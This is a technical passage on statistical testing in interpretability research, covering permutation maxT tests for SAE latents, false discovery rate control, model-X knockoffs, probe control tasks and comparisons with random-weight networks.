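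The real labels and 19 shuffles make 20 arrangements, and each latent has a score in every one. A latent's P-value in an arrangement is the rank of that score among its 20 scores, divided by 20. Ties aside, every latent ranks first in exactly one arrangement, where its P-value is 1/20. With 32,768 latents, about 1,638 have a P-value of 1/20 in each arrangement, so the smallest P-value is always 1/20. The result for the real labels therefore ties with all 19 shuffles, and its adjusted P-value is 1. Latent A scored much higher with the real labels than with any shuffle, but ranks don't measure the margin, so it has the same P-value as an unrelated latent that happened to score slightly higher with the real labels than with the shuffles.

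The table gives the smallest adjusted P-value that any latent could typically reach, assuming 32,768 independent latents.

| Shuffles | Recording the smallest P-value | Recording the largest statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 999 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 9,999 | 0.96 | 0.0001 |
| 99,999 | 0.28 | 0.00001 |
| 638,835 | 0.05 | 0.0000016 |

The middle column is no better than computing separate permutation P-values and correcting them. Users of this method in genetics know the problem. RDocumentation demonstrates the method on 100 genes with 10,000 permutations and adds that microarray data would generally need many more. The R function also offers a second set of P-values that counts ties only once, but Ge and Dudoit warn in *mt.maxT* that a procedure based on those values does not control the family-wise error rate.

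The difficulty disappears if the P-values come from a formula. When each latent has one number per prompt and the label has two values, the latent with the largest |z| always has the smallest formula P-value, so the two methods give the same answer.

### Naming individual latents

An adjusted P-value of 0.05 or less for the top latent is enough to reject the global null. To claim that this particular latent is associated with sentiment, the researcher also needs the chance of a false finding to stay low when some of the latents really are associated. A method with strong control guarantees this for any mixture of true and false nulls, while one with weak control guarantees a low error rate only under the global null. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) points out that the smallest-P-value method has only weak control in general.

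Hemerik proves that maxT gives strong control if shuffling leaves the joint distribution of the unrelated latents' statistics unchanged.

Each latent's score should depend only on its own activations and the labels, as a correlation does. A coefficient from a regression on all the latents at once does not meet this requirement, because shuffling the labels removes the effects of the latents that are truly related to the labels and so changes the noise in the other latents' coefficients.

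Latents that are individually unrelated to the label must also be unrelated to it as a group. For example, two latents might each fire on half of the favourable sentences and half of the unfavourable ones, but on the same favourable sentences and different unfavourable ones. Neither is associated with sentiment on its own, but their joint pattern is, and shuffling removes that association. The guarantee then doesn't strictly apply, although the effect on the threshold should be small with balanced labels and thousands of prompts.

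If the condition holds, the researcher can name every latent that passes, not just the top one. She can also remove those latents and recompute each shuffle's largest value from the rest. In the small table above, removing latent 2 lowers the largest value in shuffle 2 from 6.2 to 4.4. Latent 1's score of 6.2 now exceeds the largest value in all four shuffles, so it passes too, while latent 3 still fails. In a scan of 32,768 latents, this second pass hardly matters, because removing 500 of them lowers the threshold for z by only about 0.003.

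### Latents that rarely fire

A sparse latent may fire on only a handful of the 4,096 prompts. The strongest result it can then produce is for all of those prompts to have the same label. For a latent that fires on k prompts, the probability of this under shuffling is

2 × (2,048/4,096) × (2,047/4,095) × … (k fractions)

where the 2 allows for either label. With 20 prompts this comes to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, just above the threshold of 1.57 × 10⁻⁶. With 21 it is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶. So a latent that fires on fewer than 21 prompts cannot pass, even if every one of them is favourable. The sizes of its activations make no difference to this limit, because a shuffle can match the observed total only if all k prompts land on one side.

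Above the limit, a latent can still have only a few exceptions. One that fires on 30 prompts needs 28 of them to have the same label.

Working with z scores, as maxT does, makes the limit slightly stricter. For a latent that is either on or off, z can't be much more than √k, so it takes 23 prompts to get past 4.80. If the activations a₁, a₂, … vary in size, k gives way to an effective number of prompts:

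(Σa)² / Σa²

A latent that activates at 10 on five prompts and at 0.1 on a hundred others fires on 105 prompts, but its effective number is about seven, so it cannot pass.

A larger search hardly changes the limit, since doubling the number of latents adds roughly one prompt. For the 425,984 latents across 26 layers, the limit would be 24 prompts. Collecting more prompts helps much more than searching fewer latents. A latent that fires on one prompt in a thousand will fire about four times in 4,096 prompts, and needs about 21,000 prompts before 21 firings are likely. Until then, its failure to pass is not evidence about whether it represents sentiment, and a researcher should list it as untested rather than negative.

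Enkhbayar's results suggest that the limit need not exclude every sparse latent. The third-ranked latent in that study fired on only 5.2% of the inputs, which is still about 213 inputs. But Enkhbayar had already discarded all but the 512 most active latents, and acknowledges that this may miss rare but important ones.

The researcher can drop latents that fire too rarely to pass. This does not bias the test, because she can count how often a latent fires without looking at the labels. The statistician Tarone proposed the idea, and *Network-guided search for genetic heterogeneity between gene pairs* describes its use with Westfall and Young's method, where it saves a lot of computing. Dropping latents also relaxes the threshold for formula P-values. If 12,768 of the latents fired on fewer than 21 prompts, the remaining 20,000 would have a threshold of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Latents that fire on exactly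 20 prompts could pass at that threshold, so she would have to put them back and recount.

Rare latents cause the most trouble when the labels are unbalanced. Suppose only 41 of the 4,096 prompts, about 1%, contain the concept. If a latent fires on two prompts, the probability that both contain the concept by chance is about 0.0001, and its z is then 14. With a thousand such latents, at least one will reach 14 in about 9% of shuffles, so the maxT threshold rises to 14 or more, and every other latent needs a correlation above 0.22 to pass. The test remains valid but loses much of its power. CTree's default formula would do worse, because it would give this coincidence a P-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and the latent would be reported. Excluding latents that fire on too few prompts before the scan prevents both problems.

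### What to shuffle

In text data, the most obvious way of shuffling often breaks the assumption that the labels are exchangeable.

Tokens are the clearest case. If the average prompt has 20 tokens, the researcher has about 82,000 activations per latent, and it may seem wasteful to reduce them to 4,096. But all the tokens in a prompt share one label and one topic, so a latent that responds to the topic will tend to be active on many of them. If activations within a prompt have a correlation of ρ and each prompt has t tokens, the true variance of the difference in means is larger than token shuffling implies by a factor of

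1 + (t − 1)ρ

With 20 tokens per prompt, even a correlation of 0.1 between tokens in the same prompt inflates the variance by a factor of 2.9, which makes z scores 1.7 times too large. A latent would then pass the threshold of 4.80 with a correct z score of only 2.82. If all 32,768 latents were unrelated to sentiment but had this degree of correlation, about 157 would pass. The researcher should instead shuffle the labels of whole prompts, keeping each prompt's activations together.

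Prompts can also be related to one another. Many interpretability datasets come from templates, such as "The film was ___, and I ___ it". If each template produces both favourable and unfavourable prompts, the test should shuffle labels only among prompts from the same template, as CTree's cluster option shuffled ozone readings only within a month. The smallest possible groups are contrast pairs, in which two prompts differ only in the concept of interest. Each shuffle then tosses a coin for every pair and swaps its two labels on heads.

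If all the prompts from a template have the same label, shuffling labels within templates changes nothing, so the template becomes the unit of the test. Suppose 64 templates produce 64 prompts each, and half of the templates are favourable. The researcher should average each latent over each template's prompts and shuffle the 64 template labels. To pass the test, a latent would need a correlation of about 0.56 between its template averages and the label, compared with 0.075 for 4,096 independent prompts. A smaller correlation might reflect the wording of a few templates rather than sentiment.

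With very few templates, no result can be significant. Three favourable and three unfavourable templates allow 20 arrangements of the labels, and swapping the two labels throughout leaves every |z| unchanged, so the smallest possible P-value is 2/20, or 0.1. More prompts per template would not lower this minimum. Genetics has similar cases. In *Nonparametric relevance-shifted multiple testing procedures for the analysis of high-dimensional multivariate data*, the smallest possible corrected P-value is 0.108 in a simulation with 50 variables and six samples per group.

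Ordinary text collections can contain hidden blocks too. The training data of SST-2, the film-review collection that Enkhbayar sampled, includes many phrases cut from the same sentence. The original sentence would be a safer unit than the phrase. If phrases from one sentence have different labels, the simplest solution is to keep only one phrase from each sentence.

### Probes and the choice of layer

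Training fits a probe to the labels, unlike a latent, which exists before the researcher looks at any labels. For the shuffled comparison, the researcher therefore has to retrain the probe on each set of shuffled labels.

Suppose the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and a researcher trains a linear probe on all 4,096 prompts. With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 4,096 points perfectly, even with random labels. The probe therefore scores 100% on its training prompts, whether or not the model represents sentiment. To make a fair comparison, she has to retrain the probe on each set of shuffled labels. It then scores 100% every time, and the P-value is 1. If she shuffles the labels but keeps the original probe, its accuracy drops to about 50% in every shuffle, and she gets the smallest possible P-value even if the model doesn't represent sentiment.

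The same goes for every other choice that depends on the labels, such as the strength of regularisation or the best layer. Say she trains a probe at each of 26 layers and scores it on 1,024 held-out prompts. Without any real association, a single probe has a 5% chance of reaching 52.6% accuracy, and the best of 26 independent probes has a 5% chance of reaching 54.5%. Probes at neighbouring layers tend to make similar mistakes, so the correct threshold lies between the two. She can find it by shuffling the labels, retraining all 26 probes, recording the best held-out accuracy, and repeating.

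With 19 shuffles and the original run, this takes 520 trainings. Calculating a separate permutation P-value for each layer would take at least 13,208, because each layer would need at least 508 arrangements for its P-value to pass a correction for 26 tests.

Other fields already work this way. *Integration Analysis of Three Omics Data Using Penalized Regression Methods*, a study of bladder cancer, refitted its regressions in every permutation and applied maxT to the results. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a method for brain imaging, permutes whole images and reruns an elaborate processing step each time, so the step becomes part of the test statistic.

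The researcher can use less compute, but only if the held-out prompts are independent of the training prompts and played no part in training or tuning. The 26 finished probes are then fixed variables, like latents, so she can leave them as they are, shuffle only the held-out labels, and record the best accuracy over the 26 layers each time. This method doesn't apply to cross-validation, where every prompt takes part in training.

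### The procedure

1. Before looking at any results, fix the list of candidates, the way of reducing each one to a single number per prompt, the statistic, the significance level and the number of shuffles.
2. Choose the unit of shuffling. Use whole prompts if they are unrelated, prompts within a template if labels vary inside templates, and whole templates if they don't.
3. Remove latents that never fire or fire on too few prompts to pass, going only by their activations.
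4. Compute z for each remaining latent with the real labels.
5. Shuffle the labels of the chosen units, keeping each prompt's activations together. Recompute every z with the same shuffled labels and record the largest absolute value. For probes, repeat the training, the tuning and the choice of layer, and record the best score.
6. Repeat step 5 at least 19 times for a test at 0.05, and preferably 999 times or more.
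7. Give each candidate the adjusted P-value (1 + number of shuffles whose largest value is at least its own) / (B + 1).
8. If no adjusted P-value is 0.05 or lower, report no finding. Otherwise report every candidate that passes, along with the number searched, the unit of shuffling and the number of latents removed in step 3.

A P-value of exactly zero comes from mistakenly leaving the real arrangement out of the count. If a borderline latent passes with one random seed and fails with another, the test used too few shuffles. A plot of the largest |z| from each shuffle can reveal other problems. With 32,768 independent latents and balanced labels, about half of these values should exceed 4.25 and one in twenty should exceed 4.80. Duplicate latents lower both thresholds slightly. Values of 10 or more usually come from rare latents with unbalanced labels, or from a few enormous activations.

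If the researcher forgets to retrain the probe after each shuffle, its accuracy on its own training data will be very high with the real labels and almost exactly 50% in every shuffle. When the researcher shuffles whole templates and does retrain, an average accuracy well above 50% on held-out prompts means that some templates have prompts in both the training and test sets.

Shuffling the wrong unit is harder to spot because the shuffles look normal. One check is to choose a label for each template by coin toss, give that label to all its prompts, and run the entire scan, repeating this several dozen times with new tosses. Since the labels are meaningless, the scan should report a finding in about one run in twenty. If it reports one in most runs, the shuffled units are too small.

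## Controlling errors when many features are reported

A conditional inference tree selects one variable for each split, so its correction only has to cover that one choice. A feature study often reports a list, perhaps 200 latents that track sentiment, and the researcher has to decide which kind of error to limit. The maximum-statistic test limits the chance that the list contains any false entry. This is a strict standard for a list of 200, and it excludes real latents that narrowly miss the threshold.

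Whether she should control the FWER or the FDR depends on what she will do with the list. If she wants to name particular latents as sentiment features, or build a monitor on one of them, she needs to be confident in each entry and should control the FWER. If she plans to ablate every latent on the list, a false entry wastes only one ablation. A list of 200 with about 20 false entries may then be more useful to her than a list of 60 with none, and the FDR is the better rate to control. If no latent tracks sentiment, the two rates are equal, because any entry is then false. A method that holds the FDR at 0.1 will report something in at most 10% of such scans.

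### The Benjamini-Hochberg rule

Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. Sort the m P-values from smallest to largest, call the k-th one P₍k₎, and find the largest k for which

P₍k₎ ≤ kq / m

where q is the FDR the researcher will accept. Then report the k latents with the smallest P-values.

For example, if five latents have P-values of 0.01, 0.045, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.6, their limits at q = 0.1 are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The fourth P-value is the largest that is within its limit, so the rule reports the first four latents, including the second, whose P-value of 0.045 is above its limit of 0.04. Bonferroni at the same level would use a limit of 0.02 for all five and report only the first.

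In the sentiment scan, 200 rejections at q = 0.1 imply a P-value cutoff of 200 × 0.1 / 32,768, or about 0.0006, compared with 0.0000015 for Bonferroni at 0.05. This lowers the minimum correlation for rejection from 0.075 to 0.054. The cutoff matches q = 0.1 because 32,768 unrelated latents would produce about 20 P-values below it, which is 10% of the 200 rejections.

The cutoff changes with the number of discoveries, so the result for one latent depends on the others. Latent B, with a P-value of 0.0016, passes only if about 520 latents pass. The same latent with the same activations could pass in a scan for sentiment, which many latents track, but fail in a scan for a rarer concept.

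The rule also needs fine-grained P-values when discoveries are few. With 9,999 shuffles, it can't report anything unless it reports at least 33 latents.

### When latents are correlated

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, or if they have a kind of positive dependence in which a higher P-value for an unrelated latent never makes low P-values elsewhere more likely. One-sided tests on positively correlated normal scores meet this condition, but two-sided tests on thousands of latents, some of which rise as others fall, may not meet it. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, considers the dependence between SAE features too complicated for such an assumption.

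In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli published a version that works under any dependence among the tests. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 for 32,768 latents. This lowers the cutoff for 200 rejections to 0.000056, which is still 36 times Bonferroni's.

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) remark in *Panning for Gold* that the ordinary rule usually keeps the FDR below its target even when the P-values are dependent, but that the share of false entries can vary widely from one dataset to the next. In practice, this variation may be a bigger worry than the average.

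An artificial case shows how widely the false share of a list can vary around the FDR. Suppose 168 latents track sentiment so strongly that they always pass, and the other 32,600 are unrelated to it and come in 326 sets of 100 identical copies. At q = 0.1, the FDR is just under 0.1, as intended. But about 76% of scans produce a list with no false entries, and in the other 24% at least one whole set gets in, making at least 37% of the list false. No list is about 10% false, and a researcher with one dataset can't tell which kind of list they have.

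To address this, Carlson limits the probability of k or more false findings, with k fixed in advance. Setting k to 1 gives the ordinary FWER. For k = 5, the researcher takes the fifth-largest statistic from each simulated search instead of the largest, which the maximum-statistic test uses. Carlson applied this method to written answers from 758 people in a survey experiment about inflation, using 5,420 SAE features to measure what the answers mentioned. For each feature, Carlson tested whether reading an expert's account of "pent-up demand" changed how often it appeared in the answers.

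| Error limited to 5% | Features reported |
|---|---|
| Any false finding, by Bonferroni | 97 |
| Any false finding, by simulation | 106 |
| Five or more false findings, by simulation | 162 |

The last row means that, with 95% confidence in large samples, no more than four of the 162 features are false. Another result in the same paper would let the researcher add the next 13 features and still be 95% confident that no more than 10% of the 175 are false. Controlling the FDR at 0.1 wouldn't give her this confidence about her particular list.

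Duplicates cause a different problem when they are real findings. If one sentiment feature has 50 identical copies in the SAE, nothing else tracks sentiment, and all 50 copies pass, the cutoff loosens for everything else, and on average five or six unrelated latents pass too. About 10% of the latents on the list are then false, but the 50 true ones represent only one distinct feature, so the list has one true finding and five or six false ones. Candès and colleagues describe the same mismatch in genetics, where researchers interpret findings as regions of the genome but control the FDR for single variants. Carlson's 162 features also overlap, and the paper's plots merge those with similar descriptions.

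### Association alone and association given the other latents

So far every test has asked whether a latent is associated with sentiment when considered on its own, which statisticians call marginal association. That is what CTree tests. A conditional test asks whether the latent still tells us anything about sentiment once we know the activity of all the other latents. Its null hypothesis is

Y is independent of X_j, given every X_k with k ≠ j

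The difference matters most for near-duplicates. Latent A from the earlier scan fires on 400 prompts, 260 of them favourable. A near-copy could fire on 397 of the same prompts and on three others. Its z score would be highest if the three prompts it skips were unfavourable and the three it adds were favourable. Tested separately, the two latents would then have z scores of 6.3 and 6.6, and any of the methods above would report both.

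A conditional test can use only the six prompts on which latent A and the copy disagree. If the copy adds nothing to latent A, the chance that all six fall in the copy's favour is about 0.005. The corresponding probability for latent A given the copy is 0.04. Both are well above a cutoff of 0.0006, so the conditional test reports neither latent. If the two latents were identical, both conditional null hypotheses would be true, and reporting neither would be correct however strongly the pair tracked sentiment.

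Conditional tests are better than marginal tests at excluding features that are associated with the outcome only because they correlate with other features. For example, in a set of film reviews where horror films fare poorly, a latent for horror is associated with unfavourable sentiment. A marginal test would report this latent, even though it may add no information about sentiment beyond that in the latents that respond to praise and complaint.

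A marginal test can also miss latents that matter only in combination. Candès and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and a response that is 1 when exactly one coin shows heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the response, but together they determine it. The same could happen in language with one latent for negation and another for negative words. "Good" and "not bad" are favourable, while "bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. If all four are equally common, neither latent alone predicts whether a phrase is favourable. A conditional test can find both latents if its statistic allows for interactions.

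A researcher needs the marginal test to claim that a latent's activity predicts sentiment. Claiming that the latent carries information no other latent carries requires the conditional test, and whether that claim is true depends on the dictionary. It would be false in a larger SAE that included a copy of the latent.

### How knockoffs work

Conditional P-values are hard to compute with thousands of variables. Candès and colleagues avoid them with Model-X knockoffs, a method that compares each variable with a decoy.

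1. For each latent X_j, generate a knockoff X̃_j without looking at the labels. Exchanging any set of latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the labels from all the latents and all the knockoffs together.
3. Measure how much the model relies on each column, for instance by the size of its coefficient b, and compute W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|.
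4. Find the smallest t > 0 for which

   (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

5. Report every latent with W ≥ t.

A knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original. If the horror latent adds no information to the others, it is no more useful to the model than its knockoff, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. A shuffled copy would not work as a decoy because shuffling breaks those correlations. The horror latent would then outperform its copy just by being correlated with complaints.

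Because of that symmetry, latents that add nothing fall below −t about as often as they rise above t, so the number of latents below −t estimates the number of false entries above t. The added 1 makes the guarantee exact in finite samples, but it also means that at q = 0.1 the method reports either no latents or at least ten.

The guarantee holds for any relationship between latents and labels and any dependence among the latents, but the researcher must know the joint distribution of the latents, and the prompts must be independent.

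Near-duplicates are still a problem, because the method tends to report neither of two latents that almost match. The exchange condition requires the knockoff of one latent to match the other as closely as its original does, so the knockoff also nearly matches its original. Fitting the model then barely separates each latent from its knockoff, and W stays near zero for both latents.

### The 129 sentiment latents

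In November 2025 Enkhbayar used this method to select 129 sentiment latents from the 512 most active ones at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar generated 512 knockoffs and fitted a logistic regression, with a penalty on large coefficients, to the latents and knockoffs together (1,024 columns). The threshold for W was 0.158 at q = 0.1.

Choosing the 512 latents without using the labels does not bias the test, but it changes what is being tested. Each latent is compared only with the other 511, so a latent on the list may add no information beyond that in the 32,256 latents the study left out.

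The numbers are good evidence that the list as a whole includes latents that add something. With 129 latents at or above 0.158, the threshold rule implies that at most 11 were at or below −0.158. If all 512 added nothing and the knockoffs were valid, the two counts should have been about equal.

The paper also offers weaker evidence. It reports a standardised difference of 1.79 between the W values of the selected and rejected latents and calls the separation large and meaningful. But the latents were selected by their W values, and by the same formula, the top quarter of 512 draws of normally distributed noise differs from the rest by about 2.7. The paper also reports that the classifier had 77.4% accuracy on its training data, and compares this with 50% for guessing. By a rough calculation, an ordinary linear fit of 1,024 columns to 4,096 random labels would reach about 72% on its training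 data, though the penalty would lower that.

Whether the FDR was 0.1 depends on the knockoffs. Enkhbayar says the method does not assume normality, but generated the knockoffs as if the latents were normally distributed, matching only their means and covariances. Sparse latents are far from normal. For example, the latent ranked third is exactly zero on about 95% of the sentences, while its knockoff includes normally distributed noise and is almost never exactly zero. Anyone could therefore tell the original column from its knockoff without seeing the labels, which violates the exchange condition.

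This could put false entries on the list. A latent that adds no information about sentiment may fire just where another latent's effect on sentiment bends away from a straight line. It then helps a linear model fit the bend more than a knockoff that matches only the covariances does, so it scores higher than its knockoff more than half the time. Candès and colleagues found in simulations that approximate knockoffs can still control the FDR. But nobody knows which of the 512 latents add information about sentiment, so the experiment can't show what rate it achieved. One could check directly by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from 50 chosen latents, running the whole procedure many times and counting the false entries.

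The result has other limitations. Knockoffs require independent observations, but the phrases in SST-2 overlap and may not be independent. Enkhbayar's construction uses the same gap between original and knockoff for all 512 latents, and a single pair of near-duplicates can make that gap tiny. Candès and colleagues warn that this construction has very little power when there are many variables. The study also covers only one layer of one small model, with one random seed. Because the knockoffs are random, another seed would give a somewhat different list of selected latents.

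The test supports the claim that the 129 latents help a linear model predict human sentiment labels when the other 511 latents are available, which is narrower than Enkhbayar's description of them as genuine. Testing whether Pythia uses them requires interventions, as the paper partly concedes. The paper also calls latents with strongly negative W "misleading". This label has even less support, because a latent that adds nothing has a negative W half the time, and the method uses those negative values to estimate its errors.

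### Choosing three latents from the list

According to Enkhbayar, researchers who use the method can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The actual guarantee is weaker, because the 10% limit applies to the average share of false positives over repetitions of the study, and any one list may contain a larger share. The guarantee weakens further when a paper picks a few entries to discuss. Enkhbayar, for example, describes latent 8905, which fires on 74% of the sentences, as a broad sentiment pattern, and the sparse third-ranked latent as a highly specific one.

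In the favourable case where exactly 13 of the 129 latents are false, three drawn at random include at least one false latent 27% of the time. But authors discuss the latents that surprise them, and false ones are more likely to be surprising because nothing ties them to sentiment. If ten of the 13 false latents look surprising and only five of the 116 true ones do, two-thirds of the surprising latents are false. Three drawn at random from that group will include at least one false latent 98% of the time, even though the FDR of the full list is still 10%.

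Choosing the most significant entries is safer. In the Benjamini-Hochberg list of 200, the P-values of the 20 or so false entries are spread evenly between 0 and 0.0006, while those of the true entries cluster near zero. If 180 entries have P-values below 0.0003 and 20 have larger ones, each group contains about ten false entries. About 6% of the stronger group is then false, compared with half of the weaker group, so a researcher who illustrates her paper with a latent from the bottom of the list has about an even chance of choosing a false one.

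A researcher who wants to discuss individual latents can mark the ones that also pass the maximum-statistic test at 0.05. With 95% confidence, none of the marked latents is a false finding, so she can discuss whichever she likes, including those she picks because they surprise her. Carlson suggests a finer version, fixing a few values of k in advance, such as 1, 5 and 10, and printing beside each finding the smallest k at which it appears. She can also test her three favourites on new prompts, correcting for three tests, which gives a cutoff of about 0.017.

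### Other uses on model internals

Other interpretability work uses the same rule but applies it to different tests. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) compared clusters of neurons with random sets of the same size. They pooled the clusters into one P-value for each combination of network type, clustering method and measure, then applied Benjamini-Hochberg to these P-values. A significant result therefore concerns a network's clusters in general, not any particular one.

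Some recent papers correct their final comparisons for multiple testing. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the rule to 18 interventions, three on each of six models, and 14 remain significant at 0.05. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applies it to 95 tests, and 63 remain significant. This correction is worthwhile, but it does not account for any search used to choose which components to compare.

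Guo and colleagues apply the rule to the search itself, separately for each task. Their Turkish example came from a list of 39 latents selected this way. Each task has its own guarantee, which doesn't account for the further selection a reader makes by picking the task with the most interesting list.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) reports a different limit. The study removed each of 1,600 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) from a model that was assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records, and measured how far the model's preference for its chosen code fell. As a check, Saha Roy repeated the analysis at points in ordinary prose where the model had no decision to make, using a random letter in place of the chosen code. There, Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 declared 309 heads to have a positive effect and 282 a negative one.

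That is more than a third of the heads, and chance is unlikely to explain it. Removing some heads shifts the model's preference for almost any token, even a random letter. The null hypothesis of zero effect is false for those heads, so the rule correctly rejected it. Saha Roy then subtracted each head's average effect at these neutral points and tested one half of the points against the other, which gave no discoveries. A smaller q would have shortened the original list without removing the heads that affect almost every token.

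## Choosing what to randomise: labels or network weights

CTree shuffles the responses, and the sentiment scan shuffles its labels. Rejecting the null hypothesis of independence shows that the activations carry information about the label, but not that the network learned anything about sentiment, because a network with random weights can give the same result.

Suppose the researcher replaces every weight in the language model with a random number and trains a new SAE on its activations. Each word still has its own vector, though now a random one, so the SAE can learn a latent that fires whenever "awful" appears. If 60 of the 4,096 sentences contain the word and 55 of those are unfavourable, the latent has a z of 6.5, well above the threshold of 4.80 for 32,768 latents. This is not a false positive, because the latent does predict sentiment and would do so again on new sentences. But the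 association comes from the way critics choose their words, not from anything the network has learned.

Layers with random weights preserve much of the information in their input. If x is an activation vector and W is a random square matrix, W almost certainly has an inverse, so a linear probe that works on x has an exact counterpart that works on Wx. Real layers are nonlinear and lose some information, but a probe can often recover much of the input.

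A dead salmon's brain contains no information about photographs, so a multiple-testing correction was enough to remove the false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how a neural network with random weights differs, using BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018) and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some of the correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer's activations reach p < 0.05, and a correction should remove them. But a probe trained on the same activations predicts sentiment better than chance. If that accuracy comes from the words in the reviews, correcting for the number of tests will not remove it.

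### What each comparison tests

A researcher can randomise the labels, the network or the activations, depending on the question they want to answer. In the table, embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and blocks are the transformer layers that process them.

| What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|
| Shuffles labels among all prompts | Do the activations carry any information about the label? |
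| Shuffles labels among prompts or tokens that match on properties such as length | Do they carry information beyond those properties? |
| Gives each distinct word a random label (a control task) | Does the probe do better than it could by memorising words? |
| Randomises all the weights | Does training make the label easier to read? |
| Randomises the blocks but keeps the trained embeddings | Do the trained blocks do more for the label than random ones would? |
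| Rotates the activations at random | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Uses an earlier checkpoint from training | Did later training make the label easier to read? |

The rotation can test whether a particular neuron tracks sentiment, but not whether a linear probe can read sentiment from the whole layer. It mixes the neurons together but preserves every distance and angle between activation vectors, so an ordinary linear probe retrained on the rotated activations makes the same predictions as before. Every null score then ties with the real one, and the P-value is 1.

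Matched shuffles control for a confound that the researcher can identify. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains probes to recover the categories that WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, assigns to tokens. One of its controls shuffles the labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type, so a probe that detects only common tokens would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

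*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) randomises labels in two ways to test how much its probes rely on a state's position in the chain of thought. The probes predict which internal states from a model's chain of thought will produce a correct answer when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between a state and its label.

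The study scores its probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control that shuffles within positions, so they must use some information besides position. The average margin was about 0.28 in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Control tasks

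A flexible probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In part-of-speech tagging, where the labels are categories such as noun and verb, many words have the same tag nearly every time they appear. A probe that can recognise words could memorise a tag for each one.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve this way. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

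| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The two probes on layer 1 are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer learns random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

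Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Layer 1 has higher accuracy on real tags, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which would help with both the real and control tasks.

The linear probe is the same in both layers, but its accuracy on random tags differs by six points. This accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of the probe, because it also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into the same problem with a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another of the paper's experiments suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that the representations themselves may help a probe learn random labels. Low selectivity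 is therefore a reason to distrust a high accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the accuracy came from the probe alone.

Selectivity is also a difference between two scores and has no P-value. A single random assignment of tags provides one null score, so a P-value computed from it could not be lower than 1/2. With nineteen random assignments, the P-value could be as low as 0.05.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

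To test against random weights, the researcher builds B random networks with the same architecture, repeats the whole analysis on each one, including the training of the probe, and calculates

P = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

This is the same formula as for shuffled labels, with random networks in place of shuffles. The null hypothesis is that the trained network is one more draw from the same distribution as the random ones. Nobody believes this literally, but the test is useful because it compares scores on a particular task, and a trained network may not score higher than random ones on every task.

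*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks and tenfold cross-validation.

The first task was predicting the sentiment of 1,000 IMDb sentences from BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence. A linear probe beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer was its result significantly different from those for 100 models with random weights. This doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the gap grew in later layers and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

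For part-of-speech tags, the probes used 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of labelled news text. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers scored significantly above the random networks. Even there, the improvement over the random networks was much smaller than the improvement over always guessing the most common tag.

The third task used place names that Gurnee and Tegmark had compiled to study whether language models represent geography. The probes predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160M. In this task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in their blocks. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, so it explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model's final layers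 outperformed the random networks by about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores.

A gap of 25 standard deviations may mostly reflect how little the random networks differ from one another. If their R² had a standard deviation of 0.004, a gain of 0.1 would produce a gap that size. The increase in R² itself is more informative, and the study describes the trained layers' improvement over the random baseline as slight.

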